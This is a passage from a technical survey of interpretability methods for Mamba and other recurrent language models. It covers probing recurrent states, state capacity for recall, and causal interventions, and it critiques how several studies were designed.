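Decay is a separate kind of loss. With a decay of 0.9 per token, an entry keeps $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of its size after 20 tokens. Newer tokens enter at full size, so the old entry is mixed with contributions about eight times as large. If nothing else entered the state, the decay would hardly matter, because multiplying the state by 8 would undo it.

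Decay rates vary widely inside one Mamba layer. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025), which studies Falcon Mamba 7B and checks its results on Mamba 1.4B, treats the step size $\Delta_t$ as a learned forgetting gate and uses small values to find the parts of the model involved in long-term recall. But the decay factor at each token, $\exp(\Delta_{t,e} A_{e,n})$, also depends on $A$. With a step size of 0.1, a state entry whose $A$ is −1 keeps 14% of its content after 20 tokens, while one whose $A$ is −16 keeps essentially nothing. Ranking entries by the product $\Delta_{t,e} A_{e,n}$ is therefore a better way to select long-lived ones for a probe than ranking them by step size alone.

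### A regularised probe on the whole array

The most direct way to read a state is to flatten it into one long vector and train a linear probe to predict a property from it. This method is useful because it requires no assumption about where or how the layer stores the property.

A linear probe on the full state can easily overfit. One layer of Mamba-2.8B gives the probe 81,920 inputs, while a researcher might have 20,000 labelled examples. With more weights than examples, the probe can normally fit any set of labels exactly, even random ones, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the state encodes the labels. The usual remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ on large weights. The solution needs only the dot products between examples, which form a 20,000 × 20,000 table. In 32-bit precision this takes 1.6 GB, compared with 27 GB for an 81,920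 × 81,920 table.

The ridge penalty also makes old content harder to decode. Ridge regression multiplies its fit along each principal direction of the data by $s/(s+\lambda)$, where $s$ is the sum of squares of the training states along that direction. With $\lambda = 10$, the probe keeps 91% of the fit for a fresh entry with $s = 100$. After the entry decays to 12% of its original size, $s$ is about 1.5 and the probe keeps 13%. If a ridge probe fails on an old fact, the penalty may be the cause, so it is worth trying several values of $\lambda$ on the validation set before concluding that the state has lost the fact.

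One control is to train the probe on shuffled labels. This should give chance accuracy on held-out examples, and anything better points to a leak between the splits. Another is to repeat the probe on an untrained Mamba of the same shape, which shows how much of the accuracy comes from the architecture alone. Even with random weights, a recurrent network adds its inputs to a state, so a probe may well recover the last few tokens from it.

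To read the state at one position, a researcher can cut the prompt off there and save the final state, which the model must produce anyway to continue generating. This is easier than saving a state for every token.

### Probing one head, or one query

A probe with a smaller input is less likely to overfit, and Mamba-2's state is already divided into heads. With 64 channels per head, each layer of the 2.7-billion-parameter model has 80 heads, and each head's state has 64 × 128 = 8,192 numbers, so 20,000 examples outnumber the weights of a probe on one head. Probing each head separately also shows roughly where a property is represented. However, it requires 5,120 probes over 64 layers, which makes a separate test set essential, and all of them could miss a property spread thinly over many heads.

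The original Mamba has no heads, so its state must be summarized another way. The projection should be the same for every prompt, as it is with principal components fitted once to all the training states. If each state instead gets its own singular value decomposition and only the largest components are kept, their order and sign can change from prompt to prompt. The third number in one prompt's summary may then be unrelated to the third in another's.

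A better-motivated option is a probe with the form of the layer's own reading step:

$$\text{score} = p^{\top} S\, q + b$$

Here $q$ is a learned query with 16 entries and $p$ is a learned direction with 5,120, so the probe has 5,136 weights plus a constant, instead of 81,920. If either $q$ or $p$ is fixed, finding the other is an ordinary linear-probe problem, so one can fit them alternately. The fitted $q$ is the query that retrieves the property, if a single query can retrieve it.

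This probe can retrieve a value more cleanly than the model does. Suppose the two-column state holds only $v_1$ with key (1, 0) and $v_3$ with key (0.6, 0.8). The natural query (1, 0) returns $v_1 + 0.6\,v_3$, but the query (1, −0.75) returns exactly $v_1$ because it is orthogonal to the second key. Training the probe can find this query even if the model never produces it. A successful probe therefore shows that the state contains the value, not that any token in ordinary text would retrieve it cleanly.

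### The model's own readout

The third method needs no labels. It takes a query $q$, applies it to the state, and passes the result through the rest of the layer and the output step:

$$\text{Norm}\big(W_O\,(g \odot S q)\big)\,W_U$$

$W_O$ is the layer's output projection, $g$ is its gate, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The result is a list of tokens, as with the logit lens. The method uses only the model's own weights, so no probe could have learned the task itself. The query can come from another text. For example, one could save the query at the end of "Anna's locker code is" and apply it to the state left by the story about lunch.

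If the expression inside the normalisation uses the current token's own query and gate, and includes the share of the input that bypasses the state, it exactly equals the update that the layer adds to the residual stream. Checking this equality is a good test of the code. With any other query, the reading is only approximate.

The gate also depends on the token. If the state returns (2, −1), a gate of (1, 0.1) turns this into (2, −0.1), and a gate of (−0.2, 1) turns it into (−0.4, −1). Taking the query from one token and the gate from another can therefore change the decoded word. Leaving the gate out is equivalent to using a gate of all ones, which may not occur for any real token. It is safest to take the query and gate from the same token.

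The other difficulty is that the final normalisation scales even a weak and irrelevant readout up to full size, as in the logit-lens example that decoded a mixer output alone. It helps to report the length of the update before normalisation and to compare the decoded tokens with those from a state that never received the fact.

A recurrent model also allows a reading that avoids both approximations. One can save the states of all layers after a text, along with the recent inputs to the convolution, and continue from them with several questions. The model then computes its own queries and gates at every layer for each question. But this tests only what the model will answer, so it can't reveal information that the states contain but the model doesn't output.

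### Decoding the state as a table of facts

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) give the clearest decoding of a recurrent state, in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*. They trained a small Mamba on associative recall, where a prompt lists pairs of tokens, such as "A 6 B 3 C 7", then repeats a key, such as "B", and the model has to return "3". Before training, they removed the gate, nonlinearities, normalisation and residual connection and fixed the decay at 1, which left a short convolution and the update $S_t = S_{t-1} + u_t B_t^{\top}$.

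At the position of "3", the convolution puts "B" and "3" into one vector, so the layer can store "3" under a key made from "B". A model with a two-token convolution recalled the facts almost perfectly, but it failed completely when the convolution was removed. In this model, the pair enters the state at the position of the value, which supports the earlier point that the architecture does not force the one-token delay seen in Mamba-130M.

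Koren and colleagues read the state by multiplying it on one side by the queries that every token in the vocabulary would produce, and on the other by the output projection and the unembedding matrix. This gives a table with a column for each possible query and a row for each possible answer. The raw state looks random, but the table closely resembles the list of facts in the prompt, with high entries where a key and a value belong together.

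Without a gate or a normalisation, looking up a column of the table does the same calculation as querying the model, so the lookup is an exact case of the model's own readout. The experiment shows that someone who knows the right queries can read a state fully, but not by inspecting its raw entries. One reason the raw entries are hard to interpret is that many different sets of weights compute the same function. Rotating the embeddings and undoing the rotation in the next matrix changes the numbers in the state but not the answers. Koren and colleagues therefore tested their account of the mechanism on products of matrices that such rotations leave unchanged.

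The designed version of their circuit also shows how much a readout can miss. Each write puts the key token's embedding in one half of the channels and the value's embedding in the other half. The output projection uses only the value half, so the information in the key half stays in the state and never reaches the output. A probe on the flattened state could still recover which keys occurred.

It is uncertain how well this works on a pretrained model. Gating and normalisation would distort the table, and with a real vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would have 2.5 billion entries per layer. It would be practical to compute only the columns for a few relevant queries.

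### How many facts fit

Interference also sets the limit on capacity. Koren and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the probability of recalling a fact:

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aN_f + N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

$D$ is the embedding width, $N$ the number of columns in the state, $N_f$ the number of facts and $V$ the vocabulary size. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large values. The constant $a$ is 1 for a single question and about 5/4 when the prompt continues with questions about all the facts.

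The reasoning is short. The right answer gets a score of about 1, and every other token gets random noise with variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{aN_f}{ND} + \frac{1}{D}$$

The first term is leakage from the other facts, like the $0.6\,v_3$ in the two-column state. The second comes from overlap between token embeddings. Among $V$ noisy scores, the largest is around $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln V}$, and the readout is correct if the right token's score exceeds that. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives the formula.

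For a model with $D = 64$, $N = 16$ and one question per prompt, it predicts:

| Facts in the prompt | Recall, 1,024 tokens in the vocabulary | Recall, 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97% | 84% |
| 32 | 81% | 49% |
| 64 | 44% | 14% |
| 128 | 15% | 2% |

Recall declines gradually as the number of facts grows, with no sharp limit at 16, the number of columns. To keep the same accuracy, $ND$ has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

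Koren and colleagues also prove that any model with a fixed-size state needs memory that grows at this rate. They call the result "essentially optimal", referring to the growth rate rather than the amount of memory. With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, half of them values, each fact carries 9 bits, so 16 facts carry 144 bits. The 1,024 state entries that hold values have 16,384 bits at 16-bit precision, over a hundred times as many. Most of that space is used to make each fact retrievable with one multiplication.

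In Koren and colleagues' experiments, the trained linear models followed the formula closely. A complete Mamba layer, with gate and nonlinearities, also fitted it, but with $a$ about half as large, a value they chose to fit the data rather than derived. The smaller $a$ means that the layer held nearly twice as many facts when the facts far outnumbered the columns. With up to 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 1,000 facts, accuracy fell more steeply with vocabulary size than the formula predicts, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on the formula's scale. They report the best of several training runs at each size, so the results show what a state can hold rather than what a typical run achieves.

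Adding layers increases capacity in the same way as adding columns. Accuracy depended on the number of layers times $N$, so a one-layer model with 12 columns and a four-layer model with 3 columns both recalled about 38% of the facts in one setting. If the layers share the storage, each state may hold too little of a fact for a single-layer probe to detect it, even when the whole model recalls it well.

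For a single layer of Mamba-2.8B, with $D = 2{,}560$, $N = 16$ and a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula gives 50% recall at about 1,900 facts. The real model should not be expected to match this, because the formula assumes no decay, facts of exactly two tokens, and a state with nothing else to store. Koren and colleagues tested pretrained Mamba-2 models on lists of facts such as "bxwgemhg=64304", with eight-letter keys and five-digit values. Recall fell as the number of facts grew at every model size from 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest model did best, but the smaller ones did not rank consistently by size, so something besides the dimensions of the state must matter. The test scored the models' answers and did not read their states.

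### Names in a Mamba-370M state

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) provides some evidence about what pretrained states contain. The paper tests Mamba-370M on short texts that introduce three friends, such as Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and stop just before naming the person to whom Lauren and Isaac give a necklace. The correct continuation is the remaining name, "Lucas". The model gets about 96% of these right, and several experiments pointed to layer 39 of 48 as the main place where information about the names moves from one token position to another.

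They read the state of layer 39 without training a probe. For each token $i$, they took the array that it adds to the state, $W_i = \Delta_i u_i B_i^{\top}$, and computed its cosine similarity with the whole state at every position $j$. A high value at a late position suggests that the state has kept that token's contribution. The tokens directly after each name stood out. Swapping inputs to the convolution then indicated that layer 39 itself shifts the names one position forward, as Wang and colleagues found for induction in a smaller Mamba. For names of several tokens, the contribution from the position after the name's first token stood out. Other entities showed similar patterns.

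Ensign and Garriga-Alonso warn against relying too heavily on this measure because it isn't causal. Its value also depends on how many writes the state contains. If a state is the sum of three orthogonal writes of equal size, each has a cosine of 0.58 with the state. With 100 such writes, the cosine falls to 0.10, even though each write is still fully present. Differences in decay rate between channels also distort the measure, because a write that survives only in the slow channels no longer points in its original direction.

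Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also computed the similarity between each write and states from before its token appeared, which provides a useful baseline. Those states can't yet contain the write, so any similarity must come from something shared, such as an earlier mention of the same name or a component common to all writes. Only similarity above this baseline counts as memory.

They hypothesise that the state represents names linearly, partly because the layer can only add to the state and scale it down. This argument is plausible for a single mention. They also changed the vectors that enter the state-space model, which tests how the model uses names more than whether a probe can read them from the state. The results suggested that the first and second mentions of a name have different representations. A probe trained only on first mentions might miss second ones, so the training set should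 include both.

### What a state keeps in long texts

A probe tests for one property at a time. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) examines the state more broadly, using an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. Errors in the reconstruction indicate what the compression lost. The paper argues that earlier work had shown when Mamba's state loses information but not which information it loses, especially in natural text.

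A powerful decoder that reconstructs text from the state can fill in "of" in "the capital ___ France" from its knowledge of English alone, but it can't guess a phone number that way. Predictable words will therefore appear better remembered than they are. Comparing the decoder with one that is given the surrounding words but not the state would separate memory from guessing. An error doesn't prove that the state has lost the word, since the state may still hold it in a form that the decoder hasn't learned to read.

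Forgetting may not be the main problem on texts longer than those in training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) measured the states of Mamba-2 130M, which was trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. The standard deviation of the state's entries was almost twice as high at position 8,192 as at position 2,048, and particular layers and heads were responsible for the change. These measurements were taken on the state itself, but they cover only its overall statistics.

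This matters for probes because states from long prompts will differ from the short-prompt states a probe was trained on. If all entries doubled, the part of the score that depends on the state would double while the constant $b$ stayed the same, so a fixed threshold would give wrong answers. Uneven growth is worse, because noise from the few growing heads can outweigh the signal from the rest. State growth is therefore another possible reason for probe accuracy to fall with context length.

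Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose that recurrent models fail on long texts because they reach states that training never explored. To support this, they continued training from starting states taken from the ends of other texts. After about 500 steps, the models performed well at lengths far beyond 2,048, and the spread of the 130M model's states stayed roughly constant after position 2,048. The retrained model had larger states than the original at almost all positions, so size alone doesn't cause the failure. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also describe an earlier explanation by Yingfa Chen and colleagues (2024), who linked the failure to state capacity and overfitting. Chen and colleagues' remedies include forcing Mamba to forget earlier context and training on longer texts.

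Both accounts imply that a model can retain too much. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared a model's predictions with and without the first $t$ tokens of a text. In Mamba-2 1.3B, at four times the training length, removing even a short opening changed the prediction greatly. This seems to contradict a finding cited in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* that a token's influence on Mamba decays exponentially with distance.

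The two results can both be true, because exponential decay describes a token's usual influence, while the comparison by Buitrago Ruiz and Gu covers texts longer than those the model was trained on, where it no longer behaves normally. Removing the opening also makes the model start from an empty state at a later token, and a model that has overfitted to the states near the start of a text may change its prediction for that reason alone. A large change in the prediction therefore doesn't show that the state still holds the opening's content. Only reading the state could settle that, for instance with a probe for the first sentence's topic.

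### Board games and state tracking

Board games are a popular test of what a sequence model represents, because the moves determine the board exactly. *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, one person's undated report, trained a 50-million-parameter Mamba on the text of chess games. It then fitted linear probes at each layer to predict the material balance and a chess engine's evaluation of the position, using 14,000 games for training and 5,000 for testing. The report concludes that Mamba tracks the strength of the position, and it provides some evidence that Mamba tracks the pieces, but it gives the accuracies only as heat maps. It leaves probing for individual squares to future work.

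The title refers to "inner states", but the report doesn't specify whether the probes read the recurrent state, the residual stream or a layer's output. Accuracy was low at some scattered layers while their neighbours did well, which suggests that the probes read layer outputs. This pattern fits separate mixer outputs better than a residual stream, as do the odd cosine similarities in the first version of Hoang and colleagues' study. The training set contained only games that White won, so a probe could predict a growing advantage for White from the move number alone. The fair baseline is therefore the average balance at each move.

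The report credits a project by the developer alxndrTL on Mamba and Othello for part of its model configuration. Othello has 64 squares, each empty or occupied by one of two colours, so the board is a clear target for a probe. But a board game is a weak test of whether the state $S$ holds more than the residual stream $x$. A model needs most of the board to predict a legal move, so its queries will retrieve most of the board at every turn, and a probe on $x$ should do nearly as well as one on $S$. A better design would interrupt the game with unrelated text and probe both $S$ and $x$ during the interruption. If the board could still be recovered from $S$ as it became harder to recover from $x$, that would be direct evidence that the state stores information the model is not retrieving.

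A linear probe on $S$ can also fail on state tracking in a way that it doesn't on pure storage. Suppose a layer with no decay adds 1 to an entry of $S$ for each token "1", so that the entry counts the ones. The count determines whether the number of ones is odd or even, but a linear probe can't extract this, because the answer alternates as the count grows while a linear score only rises or only falls. A small nonlinear probe would succeed, so on such tasks a failed linear probe is little evidence about what the state contains.

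### States that overwrite

RWKV-7, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet change the interference example because they subtract old content before they write. In its simplest form, for a key of length 1, the rule is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + (v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

If the state stores 3 under (1, 0) and 5 under (0, 1), the key (0.6, 0.8) returns 5.8. To store 10 under that key, the layer adds only the missing 4.2, multiplied by the key, and the state becomes (5.52, 8.36).

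| Query | True value | Mamba's rule, no decay | Overwriting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 9 | 5.52 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | 13 | 8.36 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | 15.8 | 10 |

The newest value is now recovered exactly, and the older ones are recovered with less error in this case. Some loss is still unavoidable because the state has two numbers for three values. Overwriting matters most to a probe when a text changes a fact. If Anna moves from the garden to the kitchen, an overwriting layer can remove "garden", while an additive layer keeps both locations and relies on decay to weaken the older one. A probe for Anna's former location should therefore be more likely to succeed on Mamba than on Gated DeltaNet, where a failure would indicate correct updating rather than poor memory. The released models use learned write strengths and, except for DeltaNet, decays, so the overwriting is usually partial.

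The mLSTM cell in xLSTM adds values to a matrix as Mamba does, but it also keeps a running sum of its keys to normalise each readout, so a faithful readout needs both the matrix and the sum. To prevent numerical overflow, xLSTM code typically stores the matrix divided by a factor that changes from token to token. A probe should undo this scaling or use the normalised readout, since otherwise two equal memories can appear as arrays of very different magnitudes. Koren and colleagues leave xLSTM, RWKV and DeltaNet to future work. Their capacity formula assumes that every write adds to the state, so it shouldn't be applied to states that overwrite earlier content.

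### Latent knowledge in the state

Part of the research that Paulo and colleagues proposed is under way. Koren and colleagues have decoded a state's contents into tokens, in a simplified model trained on an artificial task. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso have traced names in the state of a small pretrained model. Neither study looked for knowledge that contradicts the model's answer, which the quirky-model test measures.

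Running that test on states would require few new methods. Paulo and colleagues already compute the difference between the average states of two groups of prompts to steer the model's behaviour. The same calculation on true and false statements gives a difference-in-means probe. LDA is less suitable for a state because its covariance matrix would have about 3.4 billion distinct entries for each layer of Mamba-2.8B.

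The subtraction, authors and addition tasks are the best candidates, since the fine-tuned Mamba clearly gave wrong answers on them. The probe should read the state from just before the last token's write. Otherwise it could succeed by reading information just copied from the residual stream, where the earlier probes already work. If a probe on that earlier state scored well at layers where the probe on $x$ does not, the state would hold a correct answer that the model had not retrieved.

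## Testing whether the model uses what was read

A probe that recovers a correct answer from a recurrent state shows only that the state contains the answer, which the model may never use. In the simplest case, a vector has two entries and the later layers use only the first. A probe can then recover the second entry perfectly, even though changing that entry would not affect the output.

Mamba-2.8B probably comes close to this at some layers. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, ran the model on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", then on the same prompt about Pelé. They copied single residual-stream vectors from the first run into the second and measured the indirect effect of each copy:

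$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{copied}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability of "basketball". If it is 0.8 for Jordan, 0.1 for Pelé and 0.45 after the copy, the indirect effect is 0.5.

Averaged over 400 facts, copying the vector at the subject's last token had a strong effect up to about layer 46 of 64 and almost none after that. By then, the model has already moved the information it uses to the end of the prompt, so its answer no longer depends on the vectors at the subject's last token. Those later vectors very likely still contain a good deal about Jordan, and a probe might well find his sport in them. At the prompt's last token, the effect jumps to 1 after layer 46, but late copies at that position are bound to work, as with Shinde's swaps of country vectors.

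### Random labels and control tasks

A probe's score needs checking before an intervention is worth the effort. Shuffling the labels across examples detects leaks between the training and test sets, but not a probe that has memorised words.

Suppose a researcher probes Mamba-2.8B for the business sector of 500 companies, each of which appears in 20 prompts. A residual-stream vector has 2,560 entries, so a linear probe can fit any labels to 500 companies whose vectors are linearly independent. If the same companies appear in training and testing, the probe can memorize each company's sector and score well even if the model doesn't represent sectors.

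Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much of a probe's success could be memorisation. Each company gets a random sector that stays the same in every prompt, and a second probe is trained to predict it. The difference between the two probes' scores is called selectivity. If the real probe scores 92% and the control 88%, most of the apparent success could be memorisation.

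Putting different companies in the training and test sets removes the problem, because a probe cannot predict the random label of a company it has not seen. This is the better design when there are enough subjects. Control tasks are more useful for properties such as parts of speech, where common words unavoidably appear in both sets.

### Word embeddings and untrained models

A probe can also get the answer from the prompt's words alone. If every positive review contains "excellent", a sentiment probe can succeed without a language model. Training the same probe on the average of the prompt's token embeddings, which no layer has processed, tests for this. The usual control for a layer sweep, a probe on $x_0$ at a single position, does not, because its input covers only one token. For a probe on the state, the comparison is fairer if the average gives recent embeddings more weight, since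 a decaying state also favours recent words.

An untrained model of the same architecture is a stricter baseline, especially for a recurrent model, whose state stores past inputs even with random weights.

Suppose two state entries receive the same inputs, 3 and then 5, but one has a decay of 0.9 and the other 0.5. They end at 5 + 2.7 = 7.7 and 5 + 1.5 = 6.5. The difference, 1.2, is 0.4 times the older input, so a linear probe can recover the 3 exactly. Mamba's standard initialisation gives the 16 columns of each channel different decay rates, which creates many such pairs. Recovery is less exact in practice because the step size and key vary with the token.

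Reservoir computing, a technique from the early 2000s, relies on the same effect. Engineers keep the random weights of a recurrent network fixed and train only a linear probe, called a readout, on its state. The readout can solve tasks that need memory even though the network itself has learned nothing.

An untrained transformer's attention averages almost evenly over all earlier tokens, so a recent word should be harder to recover from its residual stream than from an untrained Mamba's. A comparison of architectures therefore needs a randomly initialized baseline for each.

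A probe may recover recent words less accurately from a trained state than from an untrained one, because training can make a model discard words that later predictions don't need. The untrained baseline is more informative for properties that the text doesn't state, such as whether a claim is true. It is stricter if it keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers, because any advantage the trained model still has must come from what its layers learned.

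### New wording and a matched transformer

A probe trained and tested on one template can rely on that template's wording. In a recurrent model, a fixed template also fixes the distance between the subject and the position where the probe reads. Because the state decays, a probe that works at one distance may fail at another. Testing on templates of different lengths that were not used in training reveals both problems.

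An editing experiment by Sen Sharma and colleagues shows how much a prompt's wording can matter. They used ROME, which slightly changes one weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen new answer, such as "England" after "Emmanuel Macron is the President of". They tested each of 2,000 such edits on the original prompt, on paraphrases and on similar subjects whose answers should not change. In Mamba's early layers, edits to the matrix that feeds the convolution generalised poorly to paraphrases, while edits to the gate's matrix or the output projection did better. Testing only the original wording would have hidden this difference. Edits to the output projection gave the best results overall.

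Running the same tests on a transformer of matched size and training keeps researchers from crediting recurrence with something that most such language models would show. The two models' results need not agree, but without the comparison, a result on Mamba supports conclusions only about Mamba.

### Changing the vector along the probe's direction

To test whether the model uses a property, one can change the vector along the direction that the probe found and see whether the output changes as predicted. For a probe with weights $w$ and no constant, the smallest change that gives the vector $x$ a chosen score $t$ is

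$$x' = x + \frac{t - w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The control is a change of the same length in a random direction. If it alters the output just as much, the original effect may only come from disrupting the model's state. The effect should also be the specific one predicted, so an edit along the direction of a probe for the sport should turn "basketball" into "soccer", not merely make "basketball" less likely.

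Even a specific effect can mislead when the direction mixes two properties. In the earlier quirky-model example, one entry of the vector followed the truth, the other followed the answer the model was about to give, and the probe had the weights (4, 2). A true statement in a Bob context lies at (2, −1) and scores 6. Moving it along the probe's direction to a score of −6 gives (−0.4, −2.2), which lowers both entries. If the output changes, the model may be using only the second entry. Changing each entry separately would show which the model uses in this example, but in a real model the researcher first has to find the two directions.

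Negative results are also hard to interpret in recurrent models, because later layers may retrieve the original information from unchanged states, as in Shinde's swaps. Sen Sharma and colleagues first tried to remove one token's contribution from the state-space model's output at a later token, but Mamba could often still use the removed token because the convolution had already copied part of it into the next three positions. The nonlinearity after the convolution makes these copies hard to subtract accurately.

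They instead replaced the input to the convolution at the chosen token with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in ten layers at a time. This blocks the token's information from reaching any later position through those layers. On 700 facts, blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability most in the early layers, where the model has to combine the subject's tokens, and again around layers 43 to 48. The second range agrees with the copying experiment, in which the subject's own vector stopped mattering after layer 46. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by up to 50% in the early-middle layers.

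The method hides a token from every later position, so it can't show that information passes directly from the subject to the last token. The knockout that Endy and colleagues later used is more precise because it cuts the connection between two chosen tokens.

### A linear map from subject to answer

A probe learns from labels and may pick up a direction that the model ignores. Linear relational decoding, which Hernandez and colleagues introduced for transformers in 2023, instead estimates a linear map from the model's own derivatives. Let $s$ be the residual stream at the subject's last token in some layer, and let $F(s)$ be the vector from which the model finally decodes its answer to a given kind of question. Near an example subject $s_i$, calculus gives

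$$F(s) \approx J_i s + \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

where the matrix $J_i$ contains the derivatives of $F$ at $s_i$. A direction that doesn't affect the output has a derivative of zero, so the map ignores it.

Sen Sharma and colleagues averaged the matrix and the constant term over five example subjects for each relation. The final map is

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta\, J_\rho\, s + b$$

with $J_\rho$ the averaged matrix reduced to rank $\rho$, $b$ the averaged constant and $\beta$ a scale factor. They chose $\beta$, $\rho$ and the layer by trying a grid of values.

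To see what the averaging does in one dimension, suppose $F(s) = s^2$ and the examples are 1 and 3. The tangent lines at these points are $2s - 1$ and $6s - 9$, so the averaged map is $4s - 5$. For a new subject at 2, the map gives 3, while the true value is 4. The map would be exact if $F$ were a straight line.

The score, called faithfulness, is the share of facts for which the map gives the right answer when it replaces the model's computation. The test covered 26 relations, such as the sport an athlete plays or the city of a company's headquarters. Faithfulness exceeded 50% for 10 relations in Mamba-2.8B and 11 in Pythia-2.8B. In both models the map did poorly on relations with many possible answers.

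The difference of one relation is too small to separate the architectures, since a slight change in score could move a relation across the 50% line. The similarity is more informative because it suggests that both models turn some subjects into answers almost linearly, even though Mamba has no attention or separate MLPs. A low score doesn't mean that the model lacks the fact, because the model may retrieve it through a computation that no single linear map can approximate.

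Sen Sharma and colleagues compare faithfulness with choosing an answer at random, which is a weak baseline when one answer is common. If 70% of the athletes play basketball and there are five sports, random choice scores 20%, but a map that ignores the subject and always returns "basketball" scores 70%. The constant $b$ alone could make the map do this. Comparing the map's score with that of $b$ alone, or of always giving the most common answer, would show how much the subject's vector contributes.

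The map can also guide an intervention. To change the answer from $o$ to $o^*$, one inverts the matrix and adds

$$\Delta s = J^{-1}(o^* - o)$$

to the subject's vector, then runs the real model. In the one-dimensional example, raising the output from 4 to 6 calls for adding 2/4 = 0.5 to $s$. The true function then gives 6.25, close to the target. This is a harder test than faithfulness, since the model's later layers must respond as the map predicts. For Mamba, Sen Sharma and colleagues searched only the layers up to 48, because the subject's vector has little influence beyond them.

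### Exchanging names in Mamba-370M

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran one of the most complete tests of this kind on a pretrained recurrent model, using their task of naming the third friend.

Three experiments suggest that layer 39 of 48 is important for producing the right name. The first replaced a layer's input at one position with the input from a prompt containing a different name, and layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. In the second, removing either layer's update sharply reduced the probability of the right name. The third gave the convolutions in every layer vectors from the altered prompt, so that no layer could carry the correct names between positions. It then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set of restored layers included layers 39 and 15, and layer 39 was always chosen first. Layer 0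 was missing from 82% of the sets, so it seems mostly to process each token at its own position.

Layer 39's own convolution shifts each name one token forward, as the input swaps indicated. In this model, the convolution reaches back only two tokens instead of three because its weight for the third is always zero, probably due to a bug in the training code.

To test whether the model represents names linearly, they collected the vectors that enter layer 39's state-space model one token after each name. They averaged 50 to 100 of these vectors for each name in each of the five positions where a name can occur. To change "John" to "Mary" in the model's representation of a prompt, they subtracted the average for "John" from the vector and added the average for "Mary". Edits like this made the model rank the new name above the original more than 95% of the time. Replacing the whole vector with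 the average for "Mary" worked less well, perhaps because it also erased other information in the vector.

An edit that only destroyed the original name should succeed about 50% of the time, because the two names would be ranked at random. The 95% success rate is good evidence that the model uses these vectors to choose its answer, and that one fixed shift can replace one name with another. It is weaker evidence that the state stores names linearly. The edited vector also determines the key and the step size, so the edit may change what the layer writes, where it writes and how strongly. A more direct test of the state would add the difference between two average states to $S$ and leave the key and step size unchanged.

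Averages from the first three places were interchangeable. Either the vectors don't encode a name's place in the list, or the later computation works even when the place is wrong. Swaps involving the fourth and fifth places, where names appear for the second time, worked much less well. The neighbouring words probably don't explain this, since they also differ among the first three places. An earlier layer may already have marked the repeated names.

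Layer 39's update to the residual stream mattered only at the prompt's last token. In a reduced version of the network, deleting all of the layer's outgoing connections at other positions lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. A probe for the answer should therefore use the layer's update at the last token, while a probe for the names can use the layer's state at any position after the names enter it. This evidence comes from one task with four similar templates.

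### An ablation too broad to locate knowledge

Ablation means removing part of a model's vectors and measuring how much worse the model performs. It can locate information only if the removed part is small. An experiment on Mamba-130M in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, by Mohan and colleagues, does not meet this condition. They altered "delta-sensitive subspaces", which they selected for high variance and associate with the step size, and measured perplexity on nine kinds of fact. Perplexity rose on all nine, which they take as a sign that Mamba encodes knowledge in relatively few overlapping subspaces.

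These "subspaces" appear to be single coordinates, because the paper numbers them from 0 to 767 and the residual stream is 768 wide. In layer 20, Mohan and colleagues count 668 of the 768 (87%) as sensitive. They don't seem to state what share the factual test altered. They describe the altered coordinates as delta-sensitive in the text but as "knowledge-related" in the table's caption.

Both descriptions allow the set to be large. In an appendix comparison of the knowledge-related sets for different facts, two sets share on average up to 749 coordinates in the first layer and at least 468 in the last. A set is at least as large as its overlap with another, so even in the last layer a typical set covers more than 60% of the coordinates.

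If a fact depended on just five coordinates scattered at random, removing 668 of the 768 would miss all five only about once in 29,000 tries. The ablation would damage the fact almost wherever the model kept it, so we can't infer the fact's location from the damage. It would probably also damage grammar and everything else the layer does. A meaningful test would compare the chosen coordinates with random sets of the same size, measure perplexity on text that needs no factual knowledge, and then shrink the set until the effect disappeared.

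Other results in the paper make the factual test still harder to interpret. Zeroing any one of 435 sensitive coordinates in layer 20 lowered next-token accuracy by at least 2%, but zeroing all the layer's sensitive coordinates together raised it from 63.5% to 78.0%. Zeroing a random selection lowered it to 50.0%.

The headline perplexity increase of 394.1% is also for only one relation, the original network of a television programme. Across relations, the increases range from 46% for continents to 475% for capitals and average about 198%. The comparison model, GPT-2 Small trained on WikiText-2, isn't a matched transformer. Its perplexity fell on seven of the nine relations after the ablation, so an intervention meant to remove knowledge usually made the right answers more likely.

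### The least evidence for each claim

| Claim | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| At this layer, the model's prediction favours a certain answer | A lens that reproduces the real output at the last layer and ranks the answer above wrong answers of the same kind |
| The vector contains a property | A score on held-out subjects and new wording that clearly beats shuffled labels |
| The model computed the property, and the words alone don't reveal it | The same score, above baselines from averaged embeddings and an untrained model |
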